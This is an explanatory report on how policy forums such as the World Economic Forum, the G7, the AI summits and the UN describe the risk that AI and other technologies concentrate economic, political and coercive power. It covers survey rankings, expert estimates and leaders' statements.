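# Concentration of power through advanced technologies: how policy forums describe the risk, the arguments for and against, and the proposed remedies

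## What is meant by concentrated power, and which forums discuss it

Power is concentrated when a few people or bodies can decide matters for many others, who cannot check or remove them. Absolute monarchs, military juntas and one-party states have held this kind of power, as have chartered trading companies with their own armies in parts of Asia. Political leaders, company heads and researchers now warn that advanced technology could concentrate power on a larger scale, or make its concentration much harder to undo. Most of the warnings are about artificial intelligence (AI), though there are smaller debates, some decades old, about synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology.

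Power is already unevenly spread. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's 2025 profile for the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections and that the three richest men have around $1 trillion between them. But it also reports that over two billion people live in electoral democracies, that no company earns as much as 1% of world output, and that no country earns more than about a quarter. The warning is therefore that power could become more concentrated than it is now, when many separate bodies still hold some of it.

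### Power and its forms

In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann defines power as the ability to make people act in ways they would not otherwise have acted. He distinguishes distributive power, which some people hold over others, from collective power, which people gain jointly by cooperating. A vaccine or an electricity grid adds to collective power without determining who will be in charge. Mann similarly argues that science in general has greatly increased what human groups can do but has "very little distributive power" of its own, because it serves whoever already holds economic, political or military power. He gives nuclear physics as an example.

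AI may fit that account less well. A post on the LessWrong forum, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, applies Mann's scheme to AI and argues that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could delay carrying them out. A technology that does those people's work would change who can rule, as well as what a ruler can do.

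Three forms of power matter most for the debate.

- Economic power is control over what gets produced, who receives it and on what terms. Mann describes it as slow and cumulative, and much of it works through markets, without anyone giving an order.
- Political power is the authority to make and enforce rules for everyone in a territory.
- Coercive power is the use or threat of force, by an army, a police force or a private militia. Mann's own term is military power.

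Mann adds a fourth source, ideological power, which is the shaping of what people believe and value. It comes up in this debate mainly as a way to win or keep political power. People can use one form of power to gain another, as when a business owner finances a candidate, but this often works poorly. The LessWrong post gives the example of a powerful FBI official, who may still struggle to become rich or famous.

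Philosophers have a more precise term, domination, for the condition that the warnings describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes it as power over others that nothing adequately constrains. On an influential view, which the entry traces to Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner, someone can dominate others without using that power. A slaver who leaves the enslaved alone still dominates them, because he could interfere whenever he chose. On this view, a company head or president who holds such power dominates others even if their intentions are good.

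A known difficulty with this view is that some group of others could always stop a given person from acting if they joined forces, so a loose definition would make everyone dominated all the time. Pettit and Christian List reply that only a group organised to act together can dominate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts five companies in control of the general models on which other applications rest. If those five really compete, they do not dominate as a group by Pettit and List's definition. Critics of Pettit's view answer with an argument from the nineteenth-century labour movement that a worker who must take some employer or starve is unfree even before any particular employer has hired him. People who could not work, bank or see a doctor without some AI provider might say the same. This unresolved dispute explains why observers can disagree about whether a market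 is competitive or power is already concentrated.

### Four fears that speakers run together

Speakers who warn about "the concentration of power" may have any of four situations in mind.

| Fear | Who would hold power over whom | Main form | What normally limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market dominance | A few firms over customers, suppliers and smaller rivals | Economic | New entrants, competition law, the option of buying elsewhere |
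| State domination | A government over its own citizens | Political and coercive | Elections, courts, the press, officials who refuse |
| Power grab | A small group over a state or a company | Coercive, or control from inside | Constitutions, boards, the need for many helpers |
| Dominance by one or two countries | One or two states over all the others | Economic and coercive | Alliances, mutual trade, rival arsenals |

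The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* focuses mainly on market dominance and repeats the institute's earlier claim that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". Economists measure this dominance as market concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or capacity. Market concentration can be a source of concentrated power, but the two are different. Airbus and Boeing, for example, build nearly all the world's large passenger jets without governing anyone.

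Grey and Segerie treat corporate and state concentration of power as separate patterns, and they trace state concentration to surveillance and to automated administration that leaves officials no discretion. State domination can arise even in a country with no AI industry, because its government can import the tools. Makers of AI surveillance systems already sell them abroad.

A power grab occurs when a person or small group seizes or keeps political control outside lawful limits. People also use the term for the capture of a company, which would matter greatly if the state depended on that company's systems. 80,000 Hours describes one route to a power grab, in which a military AI is trained to obey a particular official instead of the law.

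Dominance by one or two countries differs from all of these because everyone in a dominant country might keep a full vote while foreigners lose any say over their own affairs. Grey and Segerie name the United States and China as the states whose companies can train the largest models.

A remedy for one kind of concentrated power can worsen another, so it matters which kind a speaker means. A government that nationalised its AI companies would end private market dominance but gain control of the same tools. A country that built up a single national champion to escape dependence on foreign suppliers would increase market concentration at home.

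### The three technologies

AI is software that performs tasks that otherwise require human thought, such as writing, programming or planning. Developers make general models by training them on large amounts of text and other data. Training and running these models requires compute, meaning chips and data-centre capacity. "Frontier AI" refers to the most capable general models at a given time and to the firms that build them. Most of these firms sell access and keep the trained parameters private. The makers of open-weight models publish the parameters so others can run and modify the models.

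As of October 2026, the strongest models come from a few American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis put Anthropic's newest model at the top of its composite index, with 58 points, in *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (September 2026). The Chinese company Xiaomi claims 46.3 for its best open-weight model, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (September 2026). Models now carry out long tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the evaluation group METR called its measurements unreliable for tasks that take a skilled person more than 16 hours. Fewer people have access to the most dangerous abilities than to the models themselves. OpenAI restricts the full hacking capabilities of its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers, according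 to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, often from DNA made to order. A laboratory can send a genetic sequence to a supplier, receive the DNA by post and insert it into a cell. Researchers have used such methods to make yeast that produces a precursor of a malaria drug, and the same skills could help someone build a pathogen.

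Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed manufacture of products by machines that position molecules precisely. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s and imagined devices that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves. Nobody has built such devices. The nanotechnology now on sale consists of very small structures in materials, medicines and chips, and shares little with Drexler's machines except their tiny scale.

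### The warning as a four-step argument

Few speakers explain their full reasoning. 80,000 Hours comes close for AI. The argument has four steps when stated so that it also applies to other technologies.

1. Production of the technology gathers in few hands, because cost, scarce equipment or scarce skill keeps most would-be makers out.
2. The leaders' advantage lasts or grows. For AI, the usual mechanism is a feedback loop in which the first developer to automate AI research improves its systems faster than anyone can follow.
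3. That advantage turns into political or coercive control, through wealth, through command of automated forces or through influence over what people know.
4. Existing checks fail to stop it. Courts, voters, rival companies, foreign governments and the employees who would have to carry out the orders all prove too weak or too slow.

Each step could be false. 80,000 Hours itself lists several ways power might stay dispersed. The feedback loop might fade and let those behind catch up, commercial competition might give everyone access to strong models, and AI might make governments more transparent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in an argument about AI catastrophe does not support the steps after it. Proof that three firms own most of the world's AI chips would therefore support step 1 but not the other three steps.

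The arithmetic is simple. The probability that all four steps hold is the probability of step 1, times the probability of step 2 given step 1, and so on down the list:

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

A person can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion, because the probabilities multiply. As an illustration, if each of the four factors were 80%, the product would be about 41%, and if each were 50%, it would be about 6%.

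That calculation covers only one route to concentrated power. The LessWrong post argues that power can concentrate without any developer holding a lasting lead, because if AI replaces most human labour, income and leverage pass from workers to owners of capital even while several developers stay evenly matched. Refuting step 2 therefore weakens the warning but does not disprove it.

Concentrated power is not necessarily catastrophic. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population and still allow recovery, and "existential" for those from which humanity could never recover its full potential. A cartel that overcharges hospitals meets neither standard. 80,000 Hours concedes that even a successful coup falls short of the extreme case, because no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions.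 Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and every realistic means of regaining it. Heavy dependence on machines would not be enough. The lesser cases are still harmful. On the philosophers' account, unchecked power wrongs the people under it from the start, and a citizen of a surveillance state has a serious complaint however long the regime lasts.

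### The forums and what they can decide

Binding rules on technology come mostly from national legislatures, regulators and courts, and in Europe from the European Union. The forums where leaders discuss concentrated power have much less authority, and they differ in who attends.

The World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation that Klaus Schwab started in 1971, holds its annual meeting at Davos in January. Rogelberg (2026), in *BlackRock’s billionaire CEO warns AI could be capitalism’s next big failure*, described the 2026 meeting as a gathering of thousands of executives and global leaders. Larry Fink, who runs the world's largest asset manager, opened it as the Forum's interim co-chair. The Forum can draw attention to a problem, bring companies and ministers together and publish reports, including a yearly ranking of global risks, but it cannot make laws or bind governments. Companies pay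 to belong, so those present include many of the people whose power is in question. Fink called Davos "an elite gathering" and acknowledged that many of those most affected by its discussions would never attend.

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its communiqués are not binding. But its members control large budgets, export rules and competition authorities, and they can turn an agreement into domestic law. In 2023 they issued a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. China is not a member, which limits what the group can do about rivalry between China and the United States, the two leading AI powers.

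The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and China attended. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Heads of government and ministers meet company executives, researchers and campaigners there, and each host chooses its own theme. The summits produce declarations and voluntary pledges. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a statement on AI risk, and at Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement and faced no penalty, because the summits have no permanent body to enforce their agreements.

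The United Nations has the widest membership. All 193 member states sit in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on such subjects are recommendations. In 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, which can inform and persuade but not regulate. The Security Council can bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a decision. Synthetic biology is discussed under two treaties. Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which the United States never ratified, negotiate guidance on it. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits its use for weapons but has no inspectors.

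Bilderberg is a closed annual meeting of roughly 130 politicians, executives, academics and journalists from Europe and North America that began in 1954. The organisers publish the guest list and the topics. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, and they take no votes and issue no statement. Any influence the meeting has comes from what guests later do in their own jobs. Outsiders can hardly trace this, so there is little evidence either that Bilderberg is a hidden government or that it is only talk.

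## How the World Economic Forum defines and ranks the risk

The World Economic Forum tries to rank the concentration of technology against other dangers. It publishes a *Global Risks Report* every January, in a series that began in 2006. The reports are based on the Global Risks Perception Survey, in which experts and leaders judge how severe each risk on a preset list will be. An entry on concentrated technology joined the list in the 2021 edition. Its name, content and category have since changed, so its ranks in different years are not fully comparable.

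### From "digital power" to "strategic resources"

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2021* added twelve risks to a list of 35, including "digital power concentration", which it defined as a "reduced number of individuals, businesses or states" holding critical digital assets, capabilities or knowledge. The report listed three results: holders setting prices as they please, a "lack of impartial oversight", and unequal access. The lack of oversight comes closest to what philosophers call domination, because it concerns whether anyone can check the people in control.

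The 2021 list also had a geopolitical entry, "geopolitization of strategic resources", which covered states hoarding or restricting goods, knowledge, services or technology to gain an advantage over other states. A government cutting off a rival's chip supply would have fallen under this entry, and a company dominating cloud computing under digital power.

By the 2024 edition, the World Economic Forum had renamed the digital entry "technological power concentration". It did not count the entry among that year's seven new risks, so it evidently saw the change as a revision. The new wording was broader, since "strategic technologies" can include quantum computers or gene editing as well as software and data. It also named causes (failed antitrust regulation, too little investment in innovation, and state control over key technologies), where the old wording had named results. The only effect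 it still included was that the holders could control access, and it no longer mentioned oversight. A company that served every customer on equal terms but had no oversight would have fitted the 2021 definition but arguably not this one.

The 2024 list had a separate entry for the "concentration of strategic resources", which meant minerals and materials. The Forum classed this entry as an economic risk and moved the language about discretionary pricing into it.

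A year later, *The Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) from the World Economic Forum listed 33 risks, down from 34. It had a single entry called "concentration of strategic resources and technologies", a name that no longer included the word "power". Several charts in the report shorten this to "concentration of strategic resources", so someone who looked only at the rankings would not learn that the entry covered technology.

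The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) keeps the same name and groups the entry with economic risks such as debt, asset bubbles and recession. The 2021 and 2024 entries on digital and technological power were both classed as technological risks. According to the World Economic Forum, the basic concept of each risk has stayed broadly consistent with earlier surveys, so the merged entry presumably covers what the two 2024 entries covered. This makes its score hard to interpret, because one respondent may be thinking of rare-earth mines, another of a chip factory and a third of an AI company, and all three answers go into the same average.

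### How the survey produces a rank

For the 2026 edition, the World Economic Forum collected answers between 12 August and 22 September 2025 from its own network of academics, business people, officials, staff of international organisations and members of civil society groups. It received 1,564 responses and used 1,302, discarding those that took less than two minutes, those that answered only the demographic questions, and apparent duplicates.

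Respondents first chose the one risk, out of 33, that they thought most likely to cause a material crisis on a global scale in 2026, and the Forum ranked the risks by how many respondents chose each. According to the Forum's key findings, 2% chose the concentration of strategic resources and technologies, which ranked 12th, up from 17th on the same question a year earlier. The most common choice, at 18%, was geoeconomic confrontation, the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against other countries.

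They then gave each risk a severity score from 1 (low) to 7 (high), once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Severity was supposed to take in the effects on populations, the economy and environmental resources worldwide. The Forum averaged the scores for each risk and sorted the averages:

average severity = sum of all scores for the risk ÷ number of people who scored it

In all, 1,105 people scored at least one risk. Every answer had the same weight, whether or not the respondent knew the subject. A simple average also hides disagreement. If half the respondents gave a risk a 3 and the other half gave it a 7, it would score 5, as if everyone had given it a 5.

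Respondents also answered questions about which risks trigger others and what kinds of action might reduce them. According to its overview of methods, the Forum runs a separate survey of over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies to identify the main threats to each country over the next two years, but this survey does not affect the global ranking.

In the 2021 survey, conducted in September and October 2020, more than 650 respondents rated each risk on a scale from 1 to 5, once for how likely it was within ten years and once for how much damage it would do if it happened. Digital power concentration ranked sixth by likelihood but outside the top ten by impact, below risks such as a debt crisis. The 2026 survey has no separate question about likelihood. Respondents rate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk and have to decide for themselves how much to lower their rating of a disaster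 they consider improbable.

### The ranks and what moves them

| Report | Entry | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Digital power concentration | No such ranking | 6th by likelihood, outside the top ten by impact |
| 2024 | Technological power concentration | Outside the top ten | 12th or lower |
| 2025 | Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | 12th | 13th |
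| 2026 | Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | 15th | 11th |

The 2021 rank of 6th measures likelihood and the 2026 rank of 11th measures severity, so the difference between them is not evidence that concern has faded. The 2025 and 2026 ranks are comparable. Between those years the risk rose two places in the ten-year ranking but fell three in the two-year ranking, where economic downturn climbed eight places and overtook it. A risk can lose places this way even if nobody has changed their mind about it.

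Government respondents and people aged 50 to 59 both ranked the risk 10th over ten years, one place above its overall rank, according to the World Economic Forum. The difference is small, but it suggests that the concern is not confined to critics of government and business.

The entry also leaves out much of what people mean when they warn about concentrated power. State domination falls mostly under "censorship and surveillance", which ranked 14th over two years and 15th over ten in 2026, and "erosion of human rights and/or of civic freedoms", which ranked 8th and 16th. The Forum counted coups as intrastate violence in 2024 and as state-based armed conflict in 2025. Concentrated wealth falls under inequality, which ranked 7th over both periods. No entry describes a small group that uses technology to take control of a state. The closest example is in an unranked list of less familiar dangers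 at the end of the 2021 report, where a council of outside experts described a democracy that turns authoritarian by legal means as its laws are gradually weakened.

The World Economic Forum's 2026 survey asked more directly about dominance by one or two countries. Respondents chose among four descriptions of the political environment for cooperation on global risks in ten years. Of those who answered, 68% expected a "multipolar or fragmented order" in which large and middle powers compete to set regional rules. Another 14% expected two superpowers to dominate, 12% a new order under some other superpower, and 6% a revival of the order led by the United States. Most respondents therefore expect power to become more dispersed among states. This is compatible with their ranking the concentration of resources and technologies just outside the ten most severe long-term risks, since a few companies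 could dominate a technology in a world of many rival states.

Rankings of this kind show what a group of well-placed people worry about, which matters because those people help decide where money and attention go. They are much weaker evidence of how large a risk is, because respondents' answers can follow recent events. For example, infectious disease was among the Forum's top five risks by impact in 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It was in neither the likelihood nor the impact top five in the 2020 edition, which appeared as COVID-19 was starting to spread. In the 2021 edition, after a year of the pandemic, respondents ranked it first by impact and fourth by likelihood. Respondents may be especially likely to underrate concentrated power, because it can build up for years without any single event that would bring it to their attention.

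The World Economic Forum's definition of a global risk also fits concentration of power poorly. It covers any possible event or condition that would harm a significant share of world output, population or natural resources. A regime or company could hold unchecked power over billions of people while output kept growing and nobody died. Someone who applied the definition strictly would have to rate that outcome as mild.

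### The chapter "AI in charge"

The World Economic Forum gave some reasons for the rankings in "AI in charge", a chapter of its *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024). The survey for that edition ran in September and October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and was the first to list "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" separately from those of other new technologies. Respondents ranked this risk 29th over two years and 6th over ten. In the 2026 edition it ranked 30th and 5th, so the gap between short-term and long-term concern remained.

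The chapter's explanation starts with production, where a single global supply chain favours a few companies and countries, and high barriers to entry keep it that way. Governments respond by treating AI as a matter of national security. Some try to build their own supply chains, as China has since the United States limited chip exports, while others, notably the European Union, try to weaken dominant firms. The Forum still expected production to stay heavily concentrated, in some cases because of government action.

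Once hospitals, banks and ministries depend on a few underlying systems, the companies that own those systems gain a disproportionate say in legislation and technical standards. The Forum feared that commercial motives would then steer AI development, and noted that technology companies had cut their responsible-AI teams early in recent rounds of layoffs. It also said that licensing advanced AI could entrench existing firms while improving oversight.

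The chapter's main example is health care. Data from a fitness tracker could help an insurer discriminate against customers or an employer monitor staff. Medical research might shift towards wealthy people, who can afford the constant monitoring that produces useful data. If a diagnosis was wrong, the owner of the underlying model might push the blame onto the hospital that used it, particularly in countries with too little market power to insist on better terms.

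A similar process could occur between countries. The companies and states that already produce AI can use it to reach the next breakthrough, which the Forum called a "rich-get-richer" effect. This is a version of the feedback loop in the general argument that AI concentrates power, though the chapter gives no estimate of its strength. The Forum also described forces that could counter this effect. Countries with critical minerals, such as Chile and Indonesia, could use them to bargain for access. Japan and South Korea could use their intellectual property, and Norway and Singapore their capital. India might soon be large enough to disrupt AI's development.

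Most of this concerns market dominance, lobbying and inequality between nations. The chapter's military passages cover autonomous weapons and accidental nuclear escalation, but not a leader using automated forces against his own population. The chapter supports the claim that production is concentrated and describes a plausible way for that concentration to distort regulation, but it has little on how economic influence could become political or coercive control. The Forum presented the chapter as describing one of many possible futures.

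Much of the chapter's force comes from a survey result in which respondents singled out cyber insecurity and technological power concentration as the only drivers of adverse AI outcomes. How strongly this supports the view that concentration is at the root of AI's dangers depends on the design of the question. When the World Economic Forum asks how risks are connected, respondents choose from its own list, which included neither careless engineering nor a race between AI developers. The word "only" may also reflect a cutoff. For its 2026 map of connections, the Forum left out every link that fewer than 25% of respondents had chosen. If it did something similar in 2024, other causes could have had considerable support and still not appeared.

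The two drivers also involve different problems. Concentration arises when too few people control the technology, while cyberattacks become easier as more people gain access to it, so a policy aimed at one problem might worsen the other. The chapter acknowledges both problems. It describes the market for AI applications as far more competitive than the market for the underlying models, and warns that anyone with an internet connection could use AI to produce malware or disinformation.

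Respondents favoured public education and national regulation as remedies for AI's adverse outcomes, and they saw a role for global treaties in addressing both those outcomes and technological power concentration. The Forum also relayed proposals to create an international scientific panel on AI, set tiered limits on access to computing power, and register and license the most powerful models, though the chapter describes licensing as a possible cause of entrenched power as well.

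### A panel of AI specialists

A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered only AI risks and asked for probabilities. It questioned 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions.

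The list had 24 AI risks, including "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". The definition of this risk covers the concentration of power and resources in certain groups, particularly those that own or have access to powerful AI, where this leads to unfair distribution and greater inequality. It is closer to the warnings at policy forums than the Forum's current entry is, because it includes both power and AI. But it combines two outcomes that can occur separately, since a country could share the income from AI widely while a handful of people made every important decision.

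Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts assessing each risk ranged from 34 to 163. For every risk, an expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Someone who thought a catastrophe possible but unlikely might put 10 points on the top level and spread the other 90 over the lower levels. A single score from 1 to 7 would not show this uncertainty. The experts made these estimates twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards, and then assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

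On average, the panel estimated an 18.0% chance that power centralization would cause catastrophic harm without new measures (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%). Its average severity was 3.47 out of 5, fourth among the 24 risks and just behind the top three, which all scored 3.49. With practical measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 11%. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

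Some of the experts explained in written comments why they expected the risk to persist. One argued that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which creates a cycle that technical fixes alone cannot easily break. Others pointed to economies of scale in computing and to how commercial and political power reinforce each other.

These results are compatible with the Forum's, because power centralization can be among the worst risks from AI and still rank below extreme weather or ecosystem collapse on a list of all global dangers. The Forum also surveys a broad network, many of whose members have no special knowledge of AI, rather than a panel of AI specialists.

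The 18% figure covers more than the chance that someone uses AI to seize control of a country. The top level of the study's scale, "catastrophic", begins at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or severe damage to things such as rights and democracy. Authoritarian lock-in counts, but an expert who expected monopoly prices to cost consumers more than $100 billion over five years could also have put most of the points on this level without expecting any threat to elections. Grey and Segerie set a far higher threshold for catastrophe, harm to about a tenth of the world's population. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms on the same level may not be equally bad, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong with outcomes that kill over 100 million people.

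The panel's estimates may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may worry more than other experts do, and 79% of this panel came from Europe or North America. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they set the threshold at 800 million deaths, which explains at least part of the difference. A bias shared by the whole panel would not widen the confidence interval, which describes only the panel's average answer. Power centralization was one of the risks on which the experts disagreed most, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to the lack of historical cases from which to calculate a rate.

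## What leaders have said at Davos, the G7, the AI summits and the UN

Leaders who warn about concentrated power often disagree about who is gaining it, how, and who should respond. Ten years ago at Davos, speakers mostly meant internet platform owners and governments that could use data to watch their citizens. By 2026 most were talking about a handful of AI companies, and some about the few men who run them.

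### Early warnings about platforms and data

Klaus Schwab's book *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016) set the theme for that year's Davos meeting. Schwab expected the people who supply ideas and capital, meaning inventors, investors and shareholders, to gain the most. He expected this to happen through digital platforms, which need few workers and become more useful with every new user, drawing customers towards one or two winners. He compared the three biggest companies in Detroit in 1990 with the three biggest in Silicon Valley in 2014. Both groups had revenues of roughly $250 billion, but the Detroit companies employed 1.2 million people and the Silicon Valley companies employed 137,000. The Silicon Valley companies were worth about thirty times as much on the stock market.

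Schwab also expected governments to gain new surveillance powers, though he thought the same technologies would help citizens and small groups to challenge them. He wanted businesses, governments and civil society to work together to keep the platforms open. This proposal closely resembles the design of his own Forum, and it doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for acting.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who spoke at Davos in 2018 and 2020, was more worried about the state. In 2018 he argued that power once came from owning land, then from owning machines, and would now come from owning data. He said democracies outperformed dictatorships in the twentieth century because no central office could process enough information to run a country well. He argued that AI might reverse this, because it works better the more data one body collects, and lead to what he called a digital dictatorship.

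He put the idea as a formula in 2020:

B × C × D = AHH

In Harari's formula, B × C × D = AHH, B stands for biological knowledge, C for computing power, D for data, and AHH for the "ability to hack humans", by which he meant understanding people better than they understand themselves. Nobody could put numbers into the formula, but the multiplication implies that a government with plenty of data but no computing power or no biological knowledge could not hack humans. Harari imagined a North Korea in which everyone wears a bracelet that monitors blood pressure and brain activity, so that the police learn who felt angry during the leader's speech. He also warned that a country whose data is held abroad could become a "data colony" without being invaded. He wanted governments to cooperate globally and to regulate the ownership of data, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to regulate ownership.

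### Who is gaining power, and how

In his opening speech at Davos in January 2026, Larry Fink made an argument close to Schwab's, but about AI rather than platforms. Rogelberg reported him as saying that the early gains from AI were going to the owners of models, data and infrastructure. Fink asked what would happen to everyone else if AI did to office workers what globalisation had done to factory workers. He was describing economic power, and did not claim that the owners would go on to control governments. He proposed turning more people into "owners of growth", which would also benefit his own firm, BlackRock, because it earns fees on what people invest.

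Fink returned to the subject a day later in a conversation with Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft. Business Chief's *Why did Blackrock CEO Larry Fink Open Davos with a Warning?* quotes Fink as saying "we will fail" if AI remains the domain of six hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. He gave a commercial reason, that demand for all the new computing capacity will come only if many kinds of business use AI. He also said that China would win if Western economies failed to cooperate and scale up, but scaling up usually favours companies that are already big.

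Business Chief attributes to Nadella the view that the companies and countries that spread AI fastest will win, rather than those that create it. The quotation includes the words "as an investor", so it may be Fink's. The claim contradicts the idea that control over production brings lasting power. It is more clearly true of income than of control. A hospital chain could earn far more from AI than the company that supplies it and still have no say if the supplier changed the terms or withdrew the service.

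Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, made that kind of control his main point at the New Delhi summit in February. ZDNet Korea (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported him as saying that too much power was becoming concentrated in AI and that he did not want three or four giant companies to own and control how it is made and distributed. Mistral sells open-weight models, so Mensch was also describing his own product's advantage. But Mistral was indeed much smaller than its rivals, with investors valuing it at about €12 billion the previous September, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of more than $850 billion and Anthropic at $380 billion.

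Other speakers talked about individuals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told an Indian podcast that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was concentrating in his industry, "almost overnight, almost by accident". Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, also reports him saying that who ends up leading these companies is somewhat random. In his January essay "The Adolescence of Technology", he had given a similar warning about private fortunes and said that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

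The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, has been much blunter. In February he told UN News (2026) that AI is a tool people use to exercise power, for good and for bad. In September he told the Human Rights Council that "a handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI", as Euronews' *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026) reported. In Geneva on 19 November he called global AI governance almost mediaeval, with "no checks, no balances, no participation, and no accountability". As evidence, he said that five technology companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*. The speech also contained one of the year's few descriptions of how such control might become coercive. Türk said that transport, food and health care now depend on digital systems, and that AI might soon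 be able to cut off a whole country's critical infrastructure, either by itself or in the wrong hands.

Bill Gates told The Economist in an interview published on 3 December that history would be "stunned" by how much power Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk hold, according to the Hindustan Times. Business Today's *Bill Gates warns Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei* adds that he described a culture of impunity among technology executives. Gates helped to build the industry he was criticising, as a co-founder of Microsoft, which owns a large share of OpenAI.

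Amodei's remark about randomness suggests that changing who runs these companies would not solve the problem. If chance decided who runs them, replacing all three executives would leave three other people with the same control over the same systems. Talking about a handful of men makes the problem easy to picture, but it can give the impression that different men would solve it.

Some leaders feared other states more than companies. The clearest case came in June, when the Trump administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models, citing national security. Anthropic took its latest models offline to comply but said it did not think the restrictions were warranted, according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026). Emmanuel Macron, the French president, welcomed American officials' recognition of the dangers of such models but called the move "strictly nationalist".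 He also said it had clarified the stakes, because a single government could choose to "turn off the switch", according to Nusca (2026), in *AI chiefs call for regulation collaboration at the G7 summit*. This case is much closer to domination by one country than to market dominance, because the company did not have the final say over its own product, and people in allied countries lost access through a decision in which neither they nor their governments had any part.

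### The lunch at Evian

Five days after the cut-off, on 17 June, the G7 leaders held a working lunch on AI at Evian, in the French Alps, with the heads of the companies concerned. Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of Donald Trump, and Amodei sat next to Macron. Mensch, Alexandr Wang of Meta and the heads of AI companies from Japan, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom also attended. Axios' *New global order* (2026) compared the executives' treatment to that of heads of state. It noted that Altman met separately with many of the leaders, and that he, Amodei and Wang each posed with Macron in a chair where a president or prime minister usually sits.

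Journalists could not attend, so they know about the discussion only from people in the room and from excerpts that OpenAI released. Altman's remarks are the best documented, partly because his own company published them.

The three executives agreed that governments had little time. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years, Altman expected systems of "astonishing power" in about the same time, and Hassabis spoke of three to five years. All three concentrated on the dangers of cyberattacks, biological terrorism and war. They barely mentioned jobs and inequality, which had been Fink's whole subject at Davos.

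They disagreed about who should have access to the technology and who should decide.

Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies, led by the United States, to control access to the most capable models. Its members would restrict trade in chips and components to exclude China, and would cooperate against the gravest risks. He warned that AI could become the dominant source of economic and military power for nations, and urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". He was worried here about the power of authoritarian states. His remedy would deliberately keep the technology in fewer hands, on the assumption that it is safer with the coalition.

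Hassabis proposed a technical standards body, also led by the United States, that would work closely with other democracies. The leading AI companies would support it, and it could revise its standards every three months as new risks appeared. He said the issue was too important to leave to technologists. But a body that changes its rules so often would depend heavily on the few experts who understand the newest systems, many of whom work for the companies. The companies could then shape the rules meant to restrain them, a problem known as regulatory capture.

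The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* reports that Altman told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine" and said that no single lab should be making the decisions. Technologists know a lot about AI, he said, but have no special wisdom about humanity. He called for an international forum to agree on testing standards and provide impartial analysis. Once safeguards were in place, he wanted governments to favour liberty and let people everywhere decide how to use AI. He also warned, as neither of the others did, that the real risks of AI could become a justification for concentrating power in a few hands.

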